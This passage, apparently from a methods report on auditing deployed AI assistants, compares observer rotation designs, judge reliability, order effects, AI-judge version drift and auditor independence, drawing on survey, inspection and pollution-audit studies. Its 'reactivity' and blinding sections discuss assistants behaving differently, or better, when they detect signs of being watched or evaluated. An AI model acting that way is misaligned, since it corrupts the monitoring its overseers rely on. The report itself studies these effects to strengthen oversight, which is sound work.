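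Mahalanobis called these interpenetrating networks of samples. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming wrote in 1964 that he had used nothing else for 14 years, and he dated the method to about 1936 (quoted in Rao, 2016, *On the history of certain early key concepts in Sampling Theory*).

In this report's terms, the design is fully crossed, with 25 cells, so interviewers did not need to be randomly assigned to subareas, but workers were randomly assigned to interviewers. An AI company likewise needs to assign sessions at random in every design where observers score separate sessions. If monitors can pick their own transcripts from the clinic's logs, a worried monitor may open the conversations with alarming titles. Her cell will then look bad because of the transcripts she picked, and neither crossing nor rotation removes that bias.

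### A German survey on fear of crime

Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, separated the effects of interviewers from those of places without sending any interviewer to a second place. They ran a survey on fear of crime in 160 small areas of Germany, known as sampling points. In each one, members of the research group walked a random route and listed 110 addresses. They then randomly assigned the first 64 to four simultaneous surveys: two with face-to-face interviews, by different institutes, one by telephone and one by post.

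Each institute sent one interviewer to each point, and no interviewer worked at more than one point. Every point therefore had two face-to-face interviewers, each with a random share of the same neighbourhood. If their respondents' answers differed by more than chance would explain, the difference came from the interviewers. If both sets of respondents differed from those in the next town, that difference came from the place.

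After dropping points with too few interviews, Schnell and Kreuter had 132 points, 264 interviewers and 2,280 respondents. For each of 118 survey items, they measured how much of the similarity among answers from one point was due to the interviewer rather than the place. The interviewer's share averaged 77 per cent, with a median of 82 per cent. This is surprising for questions about crime near people's homes, whose answers should depend on the neighbourhood more than most.

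The postal survey supports the result because it covered the same points with the same questionnaire but without interviewers. Clustering respondents in small areas made its standard errors about 1.1 times as large, on average, as those of a simple random sample of the same size. In the face-to-face surveys, the factor was 1.39.

The interviewer's share depended on the question. It averaged 63 per cent for items that were factual, easy, closed and inoffensive, and 87 per cent for items that lacked at least three of these qualities. It was below 13 per cent for home ownership. By analogy, auditors of AI systems might agree more closely on whether the assistant disclosed an account number than on whether it was sufficiently caring, but this is a guess.

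Schnell and Kreuter randomized the addresses but not the interviewers. Their design can estimate how much interviewers vary in general, but it cannot correct the score of a particular town, because the two people who worked there may both have been unusual. If both institutes had sent their more suggestive interviewers to the same kind of town, the calculation would have counted the interviewers' shared effect as an effect of the town. Using two observers per AI setting has the same weakness unless the observers are also randomly assigned.

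The survey institutes lost money even on this design. Schnell and Kreuter judged that moving interviewers between points would have cost far more, because neighbouring points are too alike to separate the two effects and distant ones require travel. Fieldwork also disrupted the assignment, as when one interviewer refused to return to a point where his hubcaps had been stolen. The researchers therefore let the institutes send a second interviewer to up to 10 per cent of points, provided the first stopped working there. A company that assigns auditors by lot should write a similar rule before the draw, since an auditor may withdraw from the clinic because of what she saw there.

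### How many observers are enough?

Reliability, in this context, is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences between the things being scored. If one observer has a reliability of ρ, the average of k independent observers has a reliability of

kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and a company can solve it for the number of observers it needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, does this with a target reliability of 0.75. Its plan begins with a pilot in which people rate 30 drawings for creativity and recognizability. Using bounds on the reliability of one rater, the researchers calculated that they needed 12 raters for creativity and 8 for recognizability, so they chose 12 for both.

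In the running example, one observer who sees one setting has a reliability of 0.39, the setting's share of the variance. Reaching 0.75 takes five observers per setting, or 35 people in total. When the same observers see every setting, differences in their severity no longer count as error in comparisons between settings. The reliability of one observer then rises to 0.64, and two people are enough to reach 0.75.

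Averaging can work less well with real experts. Jafari and colleagues found an overall reliability of 0.269 for one psychiatrist, so about 27 per cent of the variance in the ratings reflected differences between the AI responses. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists gave reliabilities between 0.22 and 0.56, depending on what they were rating. By the formula, a reliability of 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists overall, and 32 for the item on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where one rater's reliability was 0.087. Hiring 32 psychiatrists for each setting is impractical. A clearer definition of an acceptable boundary would probably help more than adding raters, although these three disagreed about what the AI's role should be and might not have accepted a shared definition.

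An analysis can also overstate the number of observers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied the effect of ignoring that the same people rated many items. They used real data, including 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, to simulate two AI models, one faithful to the human ratings and one with 30 per cent of its responses altered at random. They then asked how many ratings a significance test would need to tell the two models apart.

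When the simulation used one set of raters for all the conversations, the test on accuracy gave a p-value of 0.045 with 5,000 ratings. When it picked new raters for each conversation, the same number of ratings gave a p-value of 0.019, but this version understated how much one rater's habits affect the whole set of ratings.

A second dataset, which is closer to the problem of separate settings, consists of social media comments in batches of 20, with each batch having its own raters. When Pandita and colleagues took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They generally advise collecting more ratings per item, but the results were mixed. Measures that compare the full spread of opinion often did best with 40 to 100 raters per item, while for accuracy on the comments, it was most efficient to use more comments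 with one rater each.

Another difficulty is that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges provide as much information as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

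The first figure is calculated by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1) × their average correlation, which was 0.391. At that correlation, any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

If all the judges are a point too lenient in every setting, the error cancels when settings are compared. But if they are all too lenient about medical advice specifically, the error remains, and every judge added to the clinic repeats it. Neither paper measured errors by deployment setting, so it is unclear how far their figures carry over, but a company should not assume that setting-specific errors average out across ten AI judges as well as they would across ten unrelated people.

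All these calculations need variances that a company won't have at the start. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment. For choosing AI judges, it suggests running a crossed pilot with a broad set of models, then checking how the results change when each judge is left out.

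### The three designs on the same budget

Twenty-one cells of 20 sessions each, at half an hour per session, cost 210 hours of scoring. The company can spend them on three observers who see all seven settings, on seven observers in the balanced rotation, or on 21 observers who each draw one setting, three to a setting:

| | Full crossing | Balanced rotation | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
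| Observers | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Settings per observer | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Hours per observer | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Variance of a difference between settings | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Standard error of the difference, in points | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Largest standard error if one observer drops out | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Standard error of one setting's own level | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

In the third design, the difference has a variance of 2 × (0.64 + 0.36) ÷ 3, because each setting's average includes the severities of its own three observers. The other two designs remove severity from the difference. Random assignment would need about 45 observers, and more than twice the scoring, to match the rotation's precision.

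This ranking depends on how much observers differ. Write s again for the variance that interaction and noise add to one cell. The variance of a difference is 6s/7 with the rotation and 2 × (severity variance + s) ÷ 3 with random assignment. The rotation is better when

6s/7 < 2 × (severity variance + s) ÷ 3

which simplifies to a severity variance above 2s/7. With s at 0.36, the threshold is 0.10, equivalent to a standard deviation of about a third of a point between observers. In the running example, the severity variance is six times that. Below the threshold, the rotation loses because the analyst uses part of the data to correct for differences that hardly exist. Full crossing, at 2s/3, beats both designs whenever observers differ at all.

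A company's side of the threshold may depend on whether its observers are people. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* found that human essay raters differed more than AI raters in average strictness, while AI raters differed more in how they ranked the writers. With two raters and two tasks, the human scores were still more reliable (0.81 versus 0.71). Rotation corrects for differences in strictness but not in ranking, so it should help more with human auditors. The comparison with random assignment hardly matters for AI judges, because it costs little to run every judge in every setting.

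The rotation does best on the last row of the table, which is the score an average observer from the wider pool would give the clinic. This score matters if the company has promised to stay below a fixed limit. With full crossing, the three observers may all happen to be strict, which makes every setting look worse than it is by the same amount. With random assignment, the clinic's score depends on the three people who went there. The rotation uses all seven observers to estimate the clinic's score.

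Having more observers also makes it safer to apply the results to observers who took no part. A critic can reasonably dismiss a three-person study as the opinion of three people. With three observers, the interval for the severity variance ran from a quarter of the estimate to forty times it. Under the same assumptions, seven observers narrow the interval to between 0.4 and 5 times the estimate.

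All three designs involve 21 pairings of an observer with a setting, and so require 21 permissions. Full crossing needs three people who can each spare 70 hours and whom the clinic, the bank and the legal help line will all admit. Random assignment requires only ten hours from each person and access to one setting, which volunteers or busy specialists may accept, but it means training 21 people. If learning the scoring guide takes five hours, training them takes 105 hours in total, against 35 for the rotation and 15 for full crossing.

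### Why a rotation should also be random

Rotation removes an observer's severity only to the extent that she is equally severe in every setting. Suppose the former nurse scores the clinic two points higher than her general severity would predict. In the seven-setting rotation, that difference alone makes the clinic look 0.86 points worse than the two other settings she visits and 0.57 points worse than the remaining four. If she can choose her row of the rotation, this happens every time. If the company assigns the rows by lot, the clinic's score, averaged over the possible draws, reflects the whole pool of observers, including those who are unusually lenient about medicine.

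Rotation, in turn, makes the results depend less on the draw. With three observers per setting, a single lottery leaves a severity variance of 2 × 0.64 ÷ 3, or 0.43, in every difference between two settings. A rotation with lots removes that variance, so the draw affects only the interactions, which are smaller in the running example.

Drawing an observer's settings from only the seven trios in the rotation is as fair as drawing from all 35 possible trios. Fienberg and Tanur describe a theorem, published by Chakrabarti in 1963, which shows that when each block of a balanced incomplete design is equally likely to be chosen, every unit and every pair of units has the same chance of selection as in a simple random sample. Here, an observer has a three in seven chance of being assigned any given setting and a one in seven chance of being assigned any given pair.

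In 1963 and 1964, census researchers in the United States used a design between full crossing and separate observers. They wanted to compare four new interviewing procedures with the standard one, but thought it unwise to train every interviewer in all of them. They divided the interviewers in each area into two groups, and each group tested two of the new procedures alongside the standard one. The standard procedure connected the two groups because both used it. Fienberg and Tanur report that of 15 such tests by the Census Bureau with surviving records from 1957 to 1969, this was the only one that compared procedures within interviewers.

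Fear of confusing the staff may have been part of the reason. When one of the two suggested the approach at a meeting, an audience member objected that interviewers handling several questionnaires would mix them up and produce useless answers. Fienberg and Tanur accept that training and supervision must be very careful, but expect the gain in precision to be worth the effort. The objection applies more strongly to AI auditors if the settings need different scoring rules than if one guide covers them all.

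A company can also combine auditors who can move between settings with auditors who can't. Seven auditors draw lots for the rows of the rotation, and 14 others draw one setting each, so that every setting gets two of them. If the analyst weights the two sets of results by their precision, the standard error of a difference falls from 0.56 to 0.49 points. That is a modest improvement for 280 extra sessions, since three auditors who each saw all seven settings would reach the same standard error with 420 sessions instead of 700. The money is better spent on persuading a few more clients to admit a travelling auditor.

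## What rotation itself changes: order, familiarity and drift

A travelling auditor scores her third setting a little differently from her first. By then she has practised using the scoring guide, she may be tired of it, and she may still have the last setting in mind. She also knows less about each new setting than somebody who has worked there for a year. The model used so far gives every observer one fixed severity, so it leaves out all of these effects.

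### When everyone takes the same route

Suppose three observers each visit the tutoring service first, then the bank and then the clinic, because clearance for the clinic takes longest. All three settings have a true level of 5. The observers notice more with practice, so each gives scores half a point higher after every move. Their scores average 5 for the tutoring service, 5.5 for the bank and 6 for the clinic.

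The clinic looks a point worse than the tutoring service only because everyone went there last. Full crossing, where every observer scores every setting, doesn't help because each observer's scores contain the same false gap. Adding more observers on the same route wouldn't remove it either. If the observers became less attentive over time instead, the clinic would look better than it is.

The remedy is a Latin square, a timetable in which every observer visits every setting once and every setting comes once in each position:

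| Observer | Tutoring service | Bank | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 (first) | 5.5 (second) | 6 (third) |
| Q | 6 (third) | 5 (first) | 5.5 (second) |
| R | 5.5 (second) | 6 (third) | 5 (first) |
| **Average** | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The practice effect still raises each average by half a point, but it no longer makes one setting look worse than another. Differences in severity don't change this, because they raise or lower a whole row. The seven-setting rotation has the same property with only three positions.

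If the observers all move on the same dates, the square also balances changes over time, such as an update to the assistant between the second and third visits. If one observer starts in January and another in April, position and date no longer match, and the square balances only position. Either way, this works only if the change is about the same in every setting. If an update fixes only the clinic's problems, observers who visit the clinic before and after the update score different assistants, and the company should report the two periods separately.

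### Carry-over from the last setting

In this square, Q and R both go to the tutoring service straight from the clinic, and nobody goes from the clinic to the bank. If observers leave the clinic 0.6 points stricter than usual and stay that way for one visit, the tutoring service's average will be 0.4 points too high, while the clinic's and the bank's will be unaffected.

Food inspectors show this kind of carry-over. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors at restaurants, grocers and schools in three US states. Inspectors cited more violations right after visiting an establishment that had done badly or got worse, and a deterioration affected them more than an improvement did. They also cited fewer violations later in their working day. According to the food news site The Counter, these biases were larger than those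 researchers had found among judges and baseball umpires, and similar to those among loan officers.

Inspectors might instead have judged a mediocre kitchen more leniently after a filthy one. Observers of AI systems could react either way, so balancing the order of their assignments is safer than guessing the direction of the effect.

For three settings, this takes three more observers, who follow the same routes backwards. Each setting then comes directly after each of the others twice. With the same 0.6-point carry-over, scores for the tutoring service and the bank are now both 0.2 points too high. The clinic still looks slightly too good, because nobody arrives there from the clinic. But the analyst can estimate the carry-over by comparing the bank's scores after the clinic with its scores after the tutoring service, and then subtract it.

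Four settings need only four observers:

| Observer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every setting appears once in each position and once directly after each other setting. Similar timetables exist for any even number of settings, with one observer per setting. Three, five or seven settings require two observers per setting.

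The rotation in which seven observers each visit three settings lacks this second kind of balance. If the clinic is setting 1, only settings 2 and 3 receive an observer straight from it. A carry-over of 0.6 points would make the clinic look 0.34 points too good compared with those two, and at most 0.17 compared with the others. That bias may be tolerable when observers stay for weeks and begin each stay with a few sessions that don't count. Balancing the order fully matters more when monitors switch settings several times a day.

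Carry-over can also be useful to a company that only wants to find failures. The *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Biases Quality Assessment* describes schedules that would reduce the effects of a long day but exploit carry-over, presumably by sending inspectors to the worst places first. Ibanez and Toffel estimated that schedules designed around both effects could raise cited violations by 9.9 per cent on average, if they worked perfectly. But such a schedule would distort a comparison between settings, because it makes everyone stricter in the setting that comes after the worst one.

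### Fresh and returning inspectors

Familiarity also affects what an observer reports. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After allowing for differences in inspectors' standards, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had noted on a second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant.

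The effect was smaller in factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

To get this figure, Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. A factory's second audit found about 0.9 fewer violations than its first and its fourth about 2.8 fewer, possibly because factories fixed what the auditors reported. Returning auditors only come to later audits, so without that adjustment the whole decline would have been attributed to their familiarity with the factory.

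The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, not at random. None of these criteria is an obvious reason to send lenient auditors back to the same place, but Short and colleagues still can't rule out other explanations and call for randomized experiments.

Experience in the job had the opposite effect to familiarity with a factory. Teams with a longer-serving member reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Each additional training course was associated with 0.14 more violations. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn techniques on the job, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present. So an auditor with eight years of service still has that experience when she is moved to a clinic she doesn't know.

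If every observer passes through each setting once, they are all equally new to it, and most of this effect cancels. It doesn't cancel when the clinic keeps its auditor and the coding tool gets a new one. If the clinic's auditor usually reports 20 problems a month and her successor reports 15 per cent more, the clinic's count rises to 23 after the handover, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

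### Finding more and being right

A fresh inspector's higher count may mean that familiar inspectors overlook real violations, or that newcomers report things that don't matter. Short and colleagues mention earlier research on government inspectors in which new recruits knew too little about an industry to judge the risks, so they applied the rules strictly and cited everything. Similarly, a newcomer to the legal help line might record a failure each time the assistant declines to predict the outcome of a case, because she doesn't know that the service's rules require this.

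A company can check by giving both observers the same material. Suppose a newcomer and a returning observer score the same 40 sessions. The newcomer reports a serious failure in 12 and the returning observer in 9, with 7 in common. A specialist then examines all 14 reported sessions without knowing who flagged which, and reaches these conclusions:

| Reported by | Sessions | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
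| Both | 7 | 7 |
| Newcomer only | 5 | 1 |
| Returning observer only | 2 | 2 |

The newcomer reported 12 failures and was right about 8, while the returning observer reported 9 and was right about all of them. If the specialist's results had been different, the newcomer could have come out ahead. The specialist should also read some sessions that neither observer flagged, since both may have missed the same failure, and she shouldn't have formed her own habits over years in that setting.

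### New versions of AI judges

AI judges don't tire, and carry-over is easier to prevent in them than in people. If a judge scores the clinic's transcripts and then the bank's in one long conversation, the clinic's transcripts stay in its context (the text a model processes to produce its next answer) and can affect the bank's scores. Stored memories and summaries of earlier work can do the same. The company can prevent this by starting every session with a new context and identical instructions.

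A less visible problem is that a provider may replace the model behind a name. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured what happened to the scores of 977 Brazilian student essays when a newer model took over from an older one. The essays were marked from 0 to 1,000:

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
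| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest change is equivalent to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, well above the standard deviation of 0.8 between observers in the running example. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years could have concluded that its pupils' writing had become much worse. The direction of the changes was also inconsistent, since one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it stricter. The study used one hosting platform, so part of each change may come from how the platform ran the models. It also concerns essays, and the changes could be larger or smaller for deployment sessions.

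A new version of an AI judge counts as a new observer in the design, even if its name in the contract stays the same. Suppose seven AI judges follow the seven-setting rotation, and providers update all of them before they reach their third setting. The third column then contains seven new observers who each see only one setting, so it adds nothing to comparisons between settings. The first two columns form the loop from the earlier comparison of designs, and the worst standard error rises from 0.56 to 1.11 points.

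If the company has stored the transcripts, it can avoid this by having the new version score them all again. It should also request a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, though this doesn't guarantee continued access. *LLM Judges as Raters* lost access to Sonnet 4 halfway through the study because the provider withdrew it.

### Detecting drift with anchor sessions

A company can check whether an observer's standard has moved by having her score the same anchor sessions repeatedly. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a procedure for AI judges. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside a fixed set of human-scored items as anchors. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of them, chosen at random. If the assistant gets worse, only the scores for ordinary sessions change, whereas a change in the judge can move the anchor scores too.

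Small anchor sets detect only large shifts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, comparing scores on 20 essays before and after an update would have caught each of the four largest changes at least 86 per cent of the time, but detecting the 19-point change would have taken about 100 essays. This test was exploratory, not preregistered. Human monitors face a similar limit. If lapses in reading add a variance of 1 to each score, as in the earlier example, and a monitor rereads 20 anchors, a standard test will detect a drift of about 0.9 points four times in five. With 100 anchors, it will detect a drift of 0.4 points equally often.

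People may also remember the anchors, so it helps to hide them among ordinary sessions and to alternate between several comparable sets. To track a red-teamer's skill, the company would need to give her a frozen copy of the assistant to attack instead of transcripts, but she'd get better at attacking that copy.

The anchors should come from the settings where the observer works. When the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* moved from the Brazilian essays to American ones, some became much stricter relative to human markers and others more lenient. Similarly, after an update, a judge could seem stable on tutoring sessions but have become stricter on medical ones.

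*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a new judge can differ from the old one in more than severity. If all its scores differ by the same amount, the company can correct for that. If the new judge ranks sessions differently, no single correction will restore the old order, so the paper recommends scoring the material again. If the new judge can't tell good sessions from bad ones, the company should withhold that judge's scores.

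### When the assistant responds to the observer

The assistant may behave differently depending on who seems to be watching, for example if its instructions mention that researchers will evaluate the conversation. This is called reactivity. The discussion so far has assumed that only the reports vary, but with reactivity, part of the difference between two observers' reports can be a real difference in behaviour.

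To separate the two parts, each observer can score the other's sessions as well as her own:

| | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that A conducted | 6 | 5.5 |
| Sessions that B conducted | 4.5 | 4 |

A reported 6 and B reported 4. A scores the same transcripts half a point higher than B does, so scoring accounts for half a point of the difference. The other 1.5 points come from what happened in the sessions. Reactivity may not explain all of this, since A may have asked harder questions. To isolate reactivity, the company has to keep the questions the same and change only what the assistant can tell about the observer.

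Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tried something close to this. In each session, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI has consciousness. There were 20 sessions for each of five descriptions of the observer. The outcome was how much the variety of words increased between the first and last rounds:

| Observer described in the instructions | Average increase |
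|---|---|
| University researchers, evaluating | 24.9% |
| Unnamed observer, evaluating | 24.2% |
| AI auditing system, evaluating | 22.2% |
| Nobody | 20.6% |
| University researchers, as an audience only | 17.7% |

The data don't establish the paper's conclusion that the observer's identity matters and that human evaluators have a stronger effect than AI ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows differ significantly, and the AI auditor doesn't differ significantly from any other condition. The 2.7-point gap between the researchers and the AI auditor has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to 8 points. Even the gap between being evaluated by researchers and not being watched isn't significant.

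The paper itself also has problems. Its methods section describes the AI-auditor condition as active monitoring, but its theory section describes what seems to be the same condition as a reworded version of being unobserved. The paper reports two independent runs whose averages agree to the first decimal place in three of four conditions. With 20 sessions per condition and this much variation, one would expect them to differ by a point or two.

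A more reliable result is that messages were about 3 per cent longer when the instructions mentioned a passive audience, so a description of who is present can change a model's style. Word counts from a debate about consciousness are not enough to conclude that an assistant gives safer medical advice to a human auditor than to an AI one. Testing that would take an experiment that measures safety in the settings where the company uses the assistant.

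### What blinding can remove

Blinding means hiding information that could influence the result. A company can hide the observer from the assistant by using the same instructions, account type and tool names for everyone, and by omitting any notice of an audit. Monitors who read logs afterwards are easiest to hide, since they take no part in the session. A red-teamer's writing style may still identify her as a tester.

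Identical presentation gives every observer the same cues from the assistant, but those cues may still suggest a test. If the assistant behaves one point better whenever it appears to be under evaluation, every report will be one point too favourable, and rotating observers cannot reveal the error. The cues also need to be the same in each setting. If only the clinic announces its audits, any such improvement will make the clinic look safer than the other settings.

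The company can also blind the observers by removing the client's name, the model's version and earlier scores from the transcripts. This prevents an observer from marking the clinic harshly because of its reputation, or marking an update generously because she expects an improvement. But a conversation about insulin doses is obviously medical, so blinding can't stop an observer who distrusts all medical chatbots from marking it strictly. Removing too much also makes it harder to judge whether an answer was right for the patient.

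### How long to stay, and how to hand over

Short stays allow more comparisons but leave more of the work to people who are still learning the setting. Suppose seven observers have time for 60 sessions each. They can spend it on three settings with 20 sessions in each, or on six with 10 in each, and they discard some warm-up sessions at the start of every stay. The standard error of a difference between two settings, in points, is then:

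| Warm-up sessions per stay | Three settings | Six settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Six short stays are better than three longer ones if observers learn a setting quickly, but worse if they need more than about six sessions to warm up. A pilot can show roughly how long observers need before their scores settle. The law may also limit how long some auditors can stay.

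When one observer replaces another, they should overlap and independently score the same sessions. With the variances given earlier, scoring 20 shared sessions gives an estimate of the difference between two monitors with a standard error of 0.32 points, compared with 0.63 if each scores a different 20 sessions. The company can then judge how much of a later change in the setting's score is due to the handover. Before scoring, the new observer needs facts about the setting, such as what the assistant is allowed to do. She should see her predecessor's scores only after she has scored the sessions herself, because she may otherwise copy her predecessor's standards.

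A company can also keep a specialist in the clinic and send rotating observers to work beside her. The specialist notices when the assistant stops doing something it used to do, and the observers can compare the clinic with the other settings. The specialist and observers should write separate reports before they discuss anything. In the factories, the returning-auditor effect affected whole teams, many of which may have included new people too, so adding a newcomer to a joint report may not be enough to remove it.

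## Who makes the assignment and how it is kept

All of these timetables assume that observers go where they are assigned, but someone has to make the assignments, and someone may be able to change them afterwards. If a developer can reject an auditor, or an auditor can turn down the clinic, their choices can restore the link between strictness and risk that the random draw removed.

### What a veto is worth

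Suppose the company draws an auditor for each setting at random, but the clinic's managers can reject the first name. They know the auditors' reputations, so they reject anyone stricter than average, which happens half the time, and must then accept a second random draw. If severity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, this veto makes the clinic's auditor 0.32 points more lenient than the pool, on average.

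Managers gain more when they can choose freely. Picking the most lenient of three candidates gains them 0.68 points, and picking the most lenient of seven gains them 1.08, enough that a clinic whose true level is 0.8 points above the mean would on average score below the mean.

Such powers distort the comparison between settings when managers of risky settings use them more, which they have reason to do. Refusals by auditors can distort it in either direction. The clinic's score falls if strict auditors refuse to work there because they don't want to answer for what goes wrong, and rises if only people who worry about medical harm accept.

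A client can also influence an auditor without choosing her. It can decline to renew her contract after a bad report, or pay too little for her to do the work properly.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that took these powers away from the client. Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hired and paid themselves. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and water. A proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

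The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
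| Checks | Very little oversight | Repeat measurements for a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, known as back-checks. They arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had plants under the old system back-checked to compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

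Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit and 73 per cent just below it. The back-checks found 59 per cent over the limit and 19 per cent just below it. For a dirty plant, a report of narrow compliance presumably attracts less attention than a report of very low emissions.

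The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

So better auditing changed what the auditors were measuring. The same could happen with an AI system, because a developer who expects an honest report on its clinic has more reason to fix the clinic's problems before the audit. A company that compares scores from before and after such a reform can't attribute the whole change to the observers.

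### Auditors who worked under both systems

The researchers assigned plants at random to audit firms that had volunteered, in proportion to how many certified teams each firm had. The new system might have produced more honest reports because the firms that volunteered were more honest. But some of them also kept clients under the old system. In the first year, 9 of the 42 firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did.

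Like an observer who travels between two settings, these firms worked under both systems, so comparing each firm's readings across the two removes the effect of its general honesty and strictness. Readings under the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance before this correction and 18 points less likely after it, so a different mix of firms doesn't seem to explain the result.

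The evidence is weaker for a stricter measure, the gap between an auditor's reading and the back-check. The new system narrowed this gap by 0.21 standard deviations in the simple comparison and by 0.15 in the comparison within firms, but the second figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This measure had only 1,118 readings, compared with 13,170 for the other.

The comparison within firms also leaves some doubt, because a firm's plants under the new system were randomly assigned to it, while its other clients had chosen it, and the firm may have sent different teams to the two groups. Still, it seems unlikely that either difference could explain such a large change in reported compliance.

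### What the experiment can't separate

The new system combined random assignment, fixed pay and back-checks at every plant, so nobody knows what random assignment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with some checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory costs would still have to skip tests.

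Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for trends. But the researchers did not randomize the bonus, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

Under the old system, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors in the control group filed false reports despite this limit. The experiment had no group without such a limit, so it didn't test whether limits help. But a plant that has to replace a lenient auditor can look for another one.

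The results convinced the regulator, and Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also caution that their experiment lasted only two years and that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors in the longer run.

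AI companies could copy most of this, but the accuracy bonus is safer for factual questions than for questions of judgment. A pollutant has a true concentration that a second instrument can measure, but whether a chatbot was caring enough towards a patient is partly a matter of judgment. A bonus for agreeing with the checker on such a question would teach observers to imitate the checker's standards. If the same person checks everyone, that imitation makes scores more comparable between settings, but it also removes the variety of opinion that a company may want from a panel.

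A back-check also measures severity only roughly. In the seven-setting rotation, each monitor scores 60 sessions, so a 20 per cent check covers 12 of them. If lapses in reading add a variance of 1 to each person's score, the average difference between the monitor and the checker has a standard error of √(2/12), or 0.41 points. A check of this size would reveal a monitor who barely reads the sessions, but not one who is slightly lenient.

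### Limits on tenure in finance and online platforms

The accounting profession has argued for decades about whether companies should have to change their auditors. In the European Union, Regulation 537/2014 requires listed companies, banks and insurers to replace their audit firm after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company invites public bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must step down from that role after five years, but the firm can continue. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified unsuccessfully in favour of mandatory auditor rotation.

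The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, or have sold it related non-audit services in the year before the audit. The first audits date from 2024, so the ten-year limit won't require a change of auditor until the 2030s.

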